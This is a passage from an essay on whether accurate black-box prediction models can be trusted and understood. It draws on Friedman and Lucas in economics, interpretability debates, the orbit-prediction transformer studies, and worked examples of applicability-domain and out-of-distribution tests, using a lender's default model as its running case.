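The argument is weaker if the lender never extends its model. Hausman accepts that inspection matters less when the record is long, as with a friend's old Mustang that has run without trouble for seven years. A held-out test can be better evidence than such a record, because the test cases can be a random sample of the cases the model is for. *Gears vs Behavior*, an essay that argues for models that describe a system's internal parts, concedes that other models can predict very well when data are abundant and neither the distribution nor the system changes.

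A model with good average accuracy can still do badly on a small group. Suppose that ten of 1,000 test applicants are on short contracts, and the model is right about all ten. If its true error rate for such people were 25%, it would still get all ten right about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). The test is therefore weak evidence about this group. Inspecting the model could add to that evidence, for instance by showing that the model does not use contract length.

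The other remaining problem is that "never extended" may not be true. A lender can keep the same model, application form and eligibility rules while the labour market changes. Although ideas do not wear out as engines do, as Hausman notes, a generalisation whose limits nobody knows is as likely to break down as a machine is.

### Relations that break when policy changes

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas generalised Friedman's objection to the Phillips curve. Economists were using statistical models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that people would change how they made decisions in response to a new policy, and that the fitted relations would then change too.

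A stripped-down Phillips curve is enough to show how this happens. Suppose that unemployment u depends on the difference between inflation π and the inflation πᵉ that people expect, all in percentages:

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ).

As long as people expect inflation of 2%, this is the same as u = 6 − 0.5π. An economist who has data only on inflation and unemployment will find that this line fits perfectly. It predicts that inflation of 6% will bring unemployment down to 3%. The government therefore aims for 6% inflation every year. Once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%.

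The equation that includes expectations was true throughout. The fitted line failed because its constant, 6, was really 5 + 0.5πᵉ, and the policy changed πᵉ. Restricting the line to familiar values of inflation would not have prevented the failure. If inflation had once reached 6% unexpectedly, unemployment would have fallen to 3% that year, as the line predicts, and 6% would count as familiar.

*Gears vs Behavior* illustrates the difference with a gearbox that has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Someone trains a model to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using only data from people turning the crank by hand. If a motor then turns the crank much faster, the model may fail, but a check on the inputs will catch the unfamiliar speed. Suppose instead that the box has a switch that disconnects the gears, but nobody has ever used it. Once someone flips it, the predictions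 are worthless even though the crank speeds look normal.

Here too, Friedman's side can exclude the new policy by saying that the fitted line holds only while the central bank behaves as it did in the years the data cover. A model restricted in this way withstands Lucas's critique, provided that using the model does not change people's behaviour. But the user must know to include the central bank's behaviour in the restriction, and cannot learn this from the line's excellent fit.

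More realistic assumptions don't guarantee a better model either. After Lucas, macroeconomists tried to derive their models from the choices of individuals. Since they could not model everyone, they often used a single representative agent with detailed knowledge of how policy would affect it. Picchio suggests this may have made the models worse overall. They included expectations, which the Phillips curve had left out, but credited people with far more foresight than they have.

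### Which assumptions need to be true

Few of Friedman's critics want every assumption to be true. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, by Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni, proposes a weaker requirement, which Mullins summarises in *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*. Substantial assumptions, which identify the causes the model is about, should be true. Galilean assumptions isolate those causes by removing everything else, as a vacuum isolates the effect of gravity on a falling body. Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable, for example by treating a curve as a straight line.

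A modeller can then check whether a result depends on the false parts by deriving it again with different ones. If it still follows, Kuorikoski and colleagues call it derivationally robust. Their example is a model by Paul Krugman in which economic activity concentrates in one region under certain conditions. Later work reached the same result under more general Galilean and tractability assumptions. Kuorikoski and colleagues take such work as support for the causes in the model when empirical evidence is lacking.

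A result supported in this way can still be false. Suppose it follows from the substantial assumptions S as long as at least one of T₁, T₂ or T₃ is also true. If all three are false, the result could be false even though S is true. More alternatives make this less likely, especially if they differ widely, but they don't rule it out.

Modellers can do something similar with a black box by training several kinds of model on the same data. If a random forest and a neural network predict very different risks for an applicant, the prediction depends on the choice of method. If they agree, the choice may not matter much, but both could be wrong because of the same error in the lender's files. Within a model's domain, a direct test of accuracy is better evidence than agreement between models. Kuorikoski and colleagues propose checking robustness when no such test is available.

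Galbács (2019), in *Friedman’s instrumentalism in F53. A Weberian reading*, makes a related distinction between describing people accurately and identifying the real causes of their behaviour. In Weber's ideal types, an economist exaggerates a real tendency, such as the pursuit of profit, and leaves out others, so the description is inaccurate even though the cause is real. Galbács argues that Friedman's "as if" assumptions, unlike ideal types, need not identify a real cause. Most black boxes are like Friedman's assumptions in this respect, because training rewards any pattern that lowers the error, whether or not it reflects a cause.

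### What a trained model assumes

An economic theory comes with written assumptions, whereas a trained network or a random forest comes with numbers, and it is not obvious what could be true or false about it. Its user still relies on several assumptions.

One set concerns the choice of inputs. If a lender leaves out a variable z, such as the type of contract, the model can learn only an average over it:

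p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z | x), summing over the values of z.

Suppose that, among applicants with identical files, 10% are on short contracts and default 20% of the time, while the rest have permanent jobs and default 5% of the time. The average is 6.5%, and a model that predicts 6.5% is as accurate as it can be without knowing the contract type, z. If the share on short contracts rises to 40%, the average becomes 11%, even though the files and the default rate for each contract type are unchanged. Leaving out z was a negligibility assumption in Musgrave's sense, and it was safe only while the mix of contracts stayed the same.

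The choice of model class also involves assumptions, but these mostly matter outside the domain. A random forest that predicts a quantity averages outcomes from its training data, so it can never return a value above the highest outcome in that data. A polynomial's predictions can start growing without limit just beyond the data. Mullins gives this kind of difference as a reason to examine how a model works, since a modeller may prefer trees if the model will be given extreme inputs. Within the domain, a modeller can use trees without believing that the real process works like a decision tree, because the held-out error will be high if the trees approximate that process badly there.

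The mechanism that the model has learned is a calculation. The weights in a network are neither true nor false, because they are not statements about borrowers. They involve an assumption only when someone expects that a pattern the network uses will continue, for instance that homeowners will keep repaying more reliably than tenants. This weakens the comparison with a car. An economist who looks under the hood of a theory finds claims about the world and can check them against other evidence. But even a lender who fully understood a network's calculation would still need to know something about borrowers to judge whether the pattern will last.

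A restricted model must assume that future cases will resemble the data, both in their inputs and in how outcomes depend on those inputs. In *Methodology*, a comment on two defenders of Friedman, Hoover describes their instrumentalism as dissolving or ignoring the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to be like the past. A lender cannot ignore this problem. An ordinary held-out test does not check whether future cases will resemble the data, because the test cases come from the same files as the training cases. The lender can do better by training on loans made up to the end of one year and testing on loans from the next. A good result is evidence that the test year was like the ones before it, but current applicants belong to a later year, which may differ.

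## Whether an accurate black box is understood, or gives understanding

A lender that says it understands its model of loan defaults could mean that it knows how the model estimates risk from an application, that it has learned something from the model about why people repay, or only that it is justified in acting on the predictions. A manager may be justified in relying on a model without knowing how it works, and an engineer may follow every step of the calculation without learning anything about borrowers.

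Accuracy inside the training domain does not help anyone know how a model works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, use Paul Humphreys's definition that a process is opaque to people who do not know every element of it relevant to whether they should believe the result. They take this to mean that people cannot access every step, or cannot check them all in the time they have. Someone who knows a computer's circuits well can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody can do this for a large simulation, however many correct answers it gives.

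### Being entitled to rely on a model

Durán and Formanek think that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque simulation, a view they call computational reliabilism. It adapts a position in the theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say how the process works. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable, none of which requires anyone to follow the whole computation: verification and validation, tests of robustness, the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

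Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases. Reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", because a model could have been right by luck. Evidence for reliability comes from the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the way a research community comes to accept it.

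Durán's example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people wanted for or convicted of crimes. The network had an AUC of 0.954, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it ranked the two correctly about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result did not come from overfitting. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal because of their face.

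The test shows only that the network could separate these two sets of photographs. This doesn't establish that it is reliable on others, though a critic could argue that a process that is right 95% of the time is reliable by definition, whatever the theory behind it. The network would have done equally well by using some difference in how the photographs were taken. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out lighting and clothing, but nobody can list every such difference. Judging whether the result would hold for other people's photographs requires knowledge from outside the network.

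Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, acknowledge that computational reliabilism lacks a method for combining its indicators or for determining the range of cases in which a model is reliable. They discuss a neural network that Stephan Rasp and colleagues trained to replace a slow part of a climate simulation. The network was accurate on test data but could not handle sea-surface warming of more than 4 kelvin, which was outside the range of its training data. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has this problem much less. Jeffrey Skolnick and colleagues attribute its success to a nearly complete library of the shapes that single protein domains can take, so most new cases resemble earlier ones.

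For reliance inside a domain, then, accuracy on representative test cases is nearly enough, but it cannot show that a new case belongs there.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, partly because a model that does well in testing can still lead to bad decisions in court. If each of the 130 or so entries that go into a COMPAS score has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73), and a test on error-free forms would not measure the effect of these mistakes. COMPAS scores also don't account for the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for it themselves, but they can't see how the score was calculated, so they have little idea how much to adjust it.

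In Rudin's medical example, a network's readings of X-ray images turned out to depend on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and described the equipment. Such a network can do well in tests at one hospital and then lose accuracy when the hospital buys a new X-ray machine.

Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. When the data are tables of meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it. Rudin suggests a rule against deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker rule would require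 organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

A reliabilist could accept either rule. Durán claims that people can be justified in relying on an opaque model; Rudin's rule applies only where they don't need one. The disagreement is about whether evidence from outside the model is good enough. In the COMPAS and X-ray examples, a model could have a good test record that did not cover the conditions of use. Better tests, such as tests on forms that busy staff had filled in or on images from a different machine, would have caught both problems, but somebody would have had to think of them. Reading the model can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for.

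### What justifies the explanation

A user could instead keep the black box and add a method that explains its outputs. Rudin objects that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

Mullins objects to Rudin's narrow definition of an explanation but offers a stronger version of the argument in *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*. People want reasons before they trust a model with a serious decision. An interpretable model's structure provides those reasons. A black box needs a separate explanation method to provide them, and people then need a reason to trust that method. If they justify it with another method, that one needs justifying too. An interpretable model avoids this regress, so people should use one when it is available.

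The regress can stop sooner than this suggests. Suppose the explanation of the lender's model is that it rejects every applicant with an income below £20,000 and debts above £10,000. The lender can test this by submitting a few hundred such applications and counting the rejections. The test relies on a record of successes rather than a second explanation, and reliabilists accept the same kind of evidence for the model itself. Like any record, it covers only the kinds of applications the lender tried.

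An interpretable model also does not supply every reason that a user needs. Anyone can see that a rule predicts rearrest for people with more than three past offences, but it takes data to check whether such people are in fact rearrested, just as it does with a black box.

The regress is still a practical problem, because popular explanation methods can fail such checks. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used feature-importance methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a network's behaviour. Methods designed for a specific task did better.

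Mullins also gives the case against requiring interpretability. People want it as a means to other things, such as fairness, privacy and stability, and there may be other ways to achieve those. A legal requirement would have to favour some definitions of interpretability over others. These are good reasons not to treat interpretability as a goal in itself, but they don't show that a user of a particular black box has found another way to achieve what they wanted interpretability for.

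### Learning about the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that opacity is not the main obstacle to learning from a model. Buijsman and Durán explain her view with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move house if more than 70% of their neighbours belong to another group. Neighbourhoods end up segregated even if they start out mixed. It makes no difference whether someone runs the model on a draughtboard or a computer. The model can help to explain how segregation actually arose if there is good evidence that real people move because of which group their neighbours belong to. Without that evidence, it shows only how segregation could arise. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty".

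Sullivan applies this to a network that classifies moles from photographs. Dermatologists already know that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so link uncertainty is low. The network can therefore add to understanding even though nobody can follow its computation. By the same standard, link uncertainty is very high for the network that classified faces.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that Schelling's model is not opaque in the relevant way. Its users know that people move at 70%, because Schelling put the rule there, and they can look for it in real neighbourhoods. Nobody knows the corresponding rule in the mole classifier. Doctors have excellent evidence that X-rays show disease, for example, but that evidence did not support the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable". So evidence that the inputs are relevant is not enough, and someone also needs evidence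 about which features of the inputs the network uses.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose learning from the model's overall behaviour. They contrast two models of students' maths grades at schools in Portugal, where grades run from 0 to 20. The first is a straight line:

maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55).

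Each number in the first model has a meaning. A student with an average grade in Portuguese should get about 10.5 in maths, and each extra point in Portuguese is associated with another 0.77 points in maths (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). The second model, a three-layer neural network that uses all the available features, cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9. But no single weight in it corresponds to anything about students, because each weight's effect depends on all the others.

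The network as a whole does represent something. If it is accurate, its output m(x) is close to the average maths grade of students with features x. A researcher can then average its outputs over all students with a given Portuguese grade p. If m(x) were exactly right, the result would be a fact about students:

E[m(X) | P = p] = E[Y | P = p],

where X stands for a student's features, P for the Portuguese grade and Y for the maths grade. The researcher has to average over students as they actually occur. Changing the Portuguese grade while holding everything else fixed could produce combinations that no student has, and the network's accuracy says nothing about those.

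Here the interpretation depends mostly on the network's accuracy inside the domain. Across students, the mean squared gap between the two sides of the equation can't exceed the network's mean squared error. An error of 8.9 allows a typical gap of up to three grade points, although the true gap is probably smaller, because part of the 8.9 is variation that no model could predict. For a single feature, a researcher could average the recorded maths grades instead of using the network. The network becomes useful when the question involves several features and few students share each combination.

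Freiesleben and colleagues stress that, without further assumptions, this method reveals associations, not causes. It can show that students who do well in Portuguese also tend to do well in maths, but not that extra Portuguese lessons would raise maths grades. They also distinguish it from auditing a model, which aims to find out how the model would respond to any input, including impossible ones.

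Oh's defence of post-hoc explanations relies more on experiments and measurements made afterwards. Oh accepts that such explanations only approximate the model, but points out that an interpretable model only approximates the world. Scientists can still learn from simplified models, provided they know the models' limits and keep checking the results. Oh calls this "bounded factivity", meaning truth within stated limits.

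The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreas tissue and used several explanation methods to see which parts of the images mattered. The best network relied mostly on nerve structures and two types of hormone-producing cell, not on the insulin-producing beta cells that most theories of the disease emphasise. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the distance from fat cells to the clusters of hormone-producing cells and found it significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

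That is a real discovery, but the evidence for it is the measured distance. The researchers used the explanation to decide where to look, and an unfaithful explanation could have led them to the same place by luck. The example therefore supports post-hoc explanations more as a source of hypotheses than of knowledge. Oh admits to relying on a single case and having no measure of how tight the bounds should be.

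### Whether correct answers on familiar data are predictions

Many philosophers think a correct prediction supports a theory more than an accommodation does. A theory accommodates a fact when it fits a fact that its author used to build it. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) ask whether a trained model predicts or accommodates when it gets a new case right. They call a correct output y for an input x an accommodation if training selected the model to give y for that x, and a prediction otherwise.

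A correct answer on a held-out case then looks like a prediction, since the case played no part in training. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that it is not:

1. Training selects a model for the patterns it captures, not for its answers to individual inputs. A pattern, in a sense they take from Daniel Dennett, is a regularity that allows a shorter description of the data than listing every detail.
2. So training selected the model to give y for x to the extent that x contains patterns on which the model was selected.
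3. In the ideal case, a new input from the training distribution contains only such patterns.
4. So a correct answer on it is a pure accommodation.

Inputs from a different distribution share only some of the patterns in the training data, so correct answers on them reflect a mixture of learned patterns and luck. If an input shared none of those patterns, the model could answer correctly only by luck.

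They illustrate this with a network that detects breast cancer in small images of lymph-node tissue. They trained it five times, from different random starting points, on slides from one Dutch hospital. Its AUC was 0.98 on held-out slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 images from a second hospital, which stains its slides differently. They then gave each image a "prediction score", which is its average distance from the nearest training images in the network's internal representation, scaled from 0 for pure accommodation to 1 for pure prediction. When they used the ten nearest images, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. They conclude that most successes are close to accommodations, and that the network tends to fail where it would have to predict.

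One objection is that this would make famous predictions count as accommodations too. General relativity predicted that the sun bends starlight, but Einstein already had data containing related patterns. Pizzochero and Ratti answer that his theory also had to satisfy principles that did not come from those data, such as the equivalence principle. Training a network imposes only generic constraints, so the network's output for a new input depends almost entirely on its training data. In effect, they credit the theory's assumptions with some of its predictive success, a view that Friedman's critics would welcome.

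The argument is weaker where it treats held-out cases like training cases. Success on held-out images, unlike success on training images, is evidence that the network has not simply memorised the images it was trained on. If the distinction between prediction and accommodation is meant to reflect how much evidence a success provides, these two successes should get different labels.

The prediction score also has problems. Correct answers on held-out images from the first hospital should be almost pure accommodations, and their median scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.18, depending on how many neighbours the calculation used. The range at the second hospital was 0.10 to 0.19. Pizzochero and Ratti take this similarity as a sign that the second hospital's results are mostly accommodations, but it could equally mean that the score barely distinguishes predictions from accommodations. Distances in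 the network's internal representation are small when the network treats two images alike, so a network that had learned to ignore staining would give low scores to images that look quite different. The same doubt applies to their second test, on the large protein model ESM-2, where the scores were also low.

Pizzochero and Ratti are also right about the risk that a network relies on the first hospital's staining. Such a network would do just as well on that hospital's held-out slides, so only testing it on slides from elsewhere can show that it doesn't rely on the staining. They therefore hold that success on shifted data does more to confirm a model, even when most of that success is accommodation.

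Someone who keeps a model inside its training domain loses little by accepting the label "accommodation". The lender wants old patterns to recur and the model to use them. But, as with the employment and home-ownership models, the lender can't tell from the model's performance on held-out data whether it has found what makes people repay.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can predict very well without capturing the mechanism behind its data. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On systems held out from training, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its mean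 squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

Next they trained the model a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. If the model had been using something like Newton's law to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to output the force. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

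They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of test points produced five different formulas, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. For comparison, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

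The comparison is not quite fair, because the simple method was given the masses, and a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the transformer two true forces from each test orbit. They also rescaled the forces separately for each orbit, so the failure on our own solar system does not depend on the masses.

The different formulas for the five samples more likely mean that no simple formula fits the transformer's answers, since all five samples came from the same trained model. The paper instead describes the transformer as behaving as if it constructed a different law for each sample.

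Their results for the board game Othello suggest why a model can do so well without the mechanism. Models trained on lists of moves chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The original training had rewarded only predicting moves, which did not require the whole board.

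Each simulated planet followed an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had described before Newton, so a model could predict its path by working out the ellipse and continuing along it. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found evidence that transformers can do this. They traced part of the earlier failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which made it hard for the model to represent distance. They used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the model could see.

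When the model was given only the last two positions, Liu and colleagues could read the force off its internal values with an R² of about 0.999. When it was given 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the R² for the dimensions of the ellipse was about 0.998. This method can detect information in a network but can't show whether the network uses it. Still, the results suggest that a model's design influences whether it works more like Newton, with forces, or more like Kepler, with ellipses.

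The models that saw more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing by accuracy inside the domain would therefore have picked the model that represented the force less well, and this would have been the right choice for predicting orbits around a single star. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

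Restricting the inputs would not have prevented the failure that Vafa and colleagues found, because the transformer gave wrong forces for the same kinds of orbit on which it predicted positions almost perfectly. The question had changed from positions to forces, and a new question can take a model outside its domain even when the cases are familiar, as with Friedman's cigarette makers.

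## How to decide whether an input belongs to the training domain

A lender that wants to use its model only on familiar applicants needs a membership test, which decides whether an applicant is similar enough to the training data. Most such tests compute a score for how unusual an input x is and accept x if the score is below a cut-off. *Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) describes a software library for chemists that offers eleven of these tests. The tests can give different results for the same input, even when there is only one input variable.

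### Ranges, hulls and leverage

The simplest test records the smallest and largest training value of each variable. It accepts x if every one of its values lies in between:

minᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxᵢ xᵢⱼ for every variable j,

where xᵢⱼ is the value of variable j in training example i. Because this test looks at one variable at a time, it misses impossible combinations. If the lender's files include some 20-year-olds and some people with forty years of employment, a 20-year-old who claims forty years of employment will pass.

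A convex hull test catches many such cases. The convex hull of the training examples is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. With two variables, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. An input x lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training examples:

x = Σ αᵢxᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1.

*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the use of the hull as a domain for neural networks back to a 1994 paper by Courrieu. The hull can contain large regions with no data. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of training points arranged in a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle.

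Leverage comes from linear regression. Write x as a column that starts with a 1 for the constant term, and let X be the table of training inputs in the same form. Then

h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

If the linear model is correct and the outcomes have noise of variance σ², the fitted value at x has variance σ²h(x). Leverage therefore measures how much the prediction at x would vary if someone collected new outcomes for the same inputs and fitted the model again. Its average over the training examples is p/n, where p is the number of fitted coefficients and n is the number of examples. The usual limit is three times that average, 3p/n.

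Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the model is a straight line, so that p = 2 and the limit is 0.6. The formula becomes

h(x) = 1/10 + (x − 5.5)²/82.5,

where 5.5 is the mean of the inputs and 82.5 is the sum of their squared distances from it. An input of 11 has a leverage of 0.47 and is inside the domain. An input of 12 has a leverage of 0.61 and is just outside. A range test excludes both.

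Now suppose that the data contain only 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10. The mean is still 5.5, and the leverage is 1/6 + (x − 5.5)²/77.5. At 5.5 the leverage is 1/6, the lowest possible value, and 5.5 also passes the range and hull tests. But the nearest training examples are 2.5 away, while neighbouring examples within each group are only 1 apart. The low leverage is appropriate if the true relation is a straight line, because the data determine the line's height most precisely in the middle. If the true relation has a peak between 3 and 8, however, the line could be badly wrong at 5.5, and the data would not reveal the error.

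Oddly, the limit would also give a lender with less data a larger domain. With six examples instead of ten, the limit rises from 0.6 to 1, and the test accepts inputs up to about 13.5 instead of 11.9.

*Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) shows that nearly the same formula works for neural networks. It replaces x with the values in the network's last hidden layer and multiplies the result by a constant that the modeller calibrates on separate data. Before calibration, the score depends on where the training inputs lie and hardly on their outcomes.

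### Distance and density

A test that would catch the gap measures the distance to the nearest training example, minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖, or the average distance to the nearest few. The lender has to choose the units first. If it measures income in pounds and age in years, a £50 difference in income will count as much as a 50-year difference in age. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation is a common remedy. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for correlations between variables:

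√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the training inputs and Σ here stands for their covariance matrix. It measures distance from the centre of the data, so it has the same blind spot as leverage and gives 5.5 a distance of zero. In linear regression with a constant term, leverage is in fact 1/n plus the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by n − 1.

The distance to the nearest example has a different weakness. A single stray example, perhaps one with a typing error, makes everything around it look familiar. Density estimates avoid this because they take account of how many examples are nearby. Schultz and colleagues use kernel density estimation (KDE), which places a small bump on each training example and adds the bumps up. They turn the result into a dissimilarity score:

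d(x) = 1 − KDE(x) / (the highest KDE value at any training example).

The score is 0 where the training data are densest and 1 where the estimated density is zero. The density estimate places a bump on each training example. Each bump extends only a limited distance, called the bandwidth, so any input further than that from every example scores exactly 1.

For the data with the gap, and a bandwidth of 1.5, the tests give these results:

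| Test | x = 5.5 | x = 11 | x = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range or hull | inside | outside | outside |
| Leverage (limit 1) | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Distance to nearest example | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Density score d | 1 | 0.74 | 1 |

The leverage test accepts all three inputs. The range test accepts only 5.5, and a density test with a cut-off of 0.9 accepts only 11. The density result also depends on the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 3, the score at 5.5 would fall to 0.78 and that input would pass.

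Density also depends on how the modeller records the variables. Suppose incomes of £20,000 and £40,000 are equally dense in the lender's files. If the lender switches to the logarithm of income, £40,000 becomes twice as dense as £20,000, even though the applicants are the same.

### When there are many inputs

These tests become much harder to use as the number of variables grows. Suppose the lender has 1,000 past applicants and 1,000 independent continuous variables, and a new applicant comes from exactly the same distribution. On any single variable, the new value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001 values. It is the largest with probability 1/1001 and the smallest with the same probability, so it falls within the observed range with probability 999/1001. To pass the range test, the applicant has to do this on all 1,000 variables, and the probability of that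 is

(999/1001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14.

The test would reject about 86% of applicants from the distribution it is meant to represent, but only 2% if there were ten variables.

The hull lies inside these ranges, so it can only be stricter. In this example it would accept nobody, because the hull of 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions has no volume, just as a triangle formed by three points in a room has none. A new point therefore has no chance of landing in it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull "ultimately useless" once variables outnumber examples. Grasselli and colleagues note that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so collecting more is not a practical remedy.

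Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue from theory and experiments in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new samples almost surely fall outside the convex hull of the training data in any dataset with more than 100 dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that in image classification, all test images fall outside the hull of the training images, and that classifying them requires significant extrapolation even when only 64 features describe each image.

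Image classifiers nevertheless get most test images right. Balestriero and colleagues therefore doubt that extrapolation, as usually defined (prediction outside the hull), indicates how well a model will generalise. If nearly all of a lender's held-out applicants were outside the hull, the model's measured accuracy mostly reflects predictions made there. Excluding new applicants from the domain because they are outside the hull would discard the kind of predictions the lender has already tested.

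One response is to relax the test by enlarging the hull. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* discusses this option, since the plain hull may be too conservative. Another response is to use distances, but these also become less informative in high dimensions. Suppose each of the 1,000 variables is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Two random applicants are then about 45 units apart (√2000 ≈ 44.7), and the standard deviation of this distance is only about 1. Someone who is ordinary on 999 variables but ten standard deviations from the mean on the last would be about 46 units from a typical past applicant. A distance test would barely distinguish this person from other applicants, though a range test would reject them. Schultz and colleagues also warn that their density estimate may be inadequate when there are very many features.

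Real variables are rarely independent, so a thousand measurements of a material may vary together along a much smaller number of directions. A modeller can simplify the test by running it on only those directions. But they are chosen because the training data vary most along them, so the test can miss an input that is unusual only in another direction.

### Detectors that use the network itself

Distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity, because moving a photograph a few pixels to the left changes most of its pixel values. Researchers who work with images and text therefore often use the trained network itself to test whether an input belongs to the training domain. They call these tests out-of-distribution detectors.

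One popular score uses the network's outputs. A classifier gives each class c a probability p(c | x), and the detector treats x as unfamiliar if the largest of these, max p(c | x), is low. Another uses the hidden layers. If e(x) is the list of values in the network's last hidden layer, μ_c is its average over training examples of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of these values, then the detector computes

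min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that neither score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. The first measures whether the network is unsure which label to give, and the second measures whether the input produces unusual internal values. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but the hidden-layer score separated dogs from these classes with an AUC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network had only needed to learn what distinguishes cats from vehicles, and dogs look much the same as cats in those respects.

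A network's output score can be low for inputs from the training domain and high for inputs outside it. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show several objects, so a network gives no single label a high score even though the photographs come from its training distribution. Detectors separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUC of only about 0.6. Networks also gave pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, scores as high as those for familiar images.

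Li and colleagues then consider the usual remedies. One is to add a class for "anything else". They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another remedy is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliarity. The uncertainty this measures shrinks towards zero as the training data grow, although unfamiliar inputs still exist. Larger networks do better, but the improvement with size is slow. Even for the largest network they tested, a classifier trained on the hidden-layer values of both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than five points short of a perfect AUC.

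The most fundamental part of their argument applies to density estimates as well. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x came from some other source are proportional to

p(x | other source) / p(x | training distribution).

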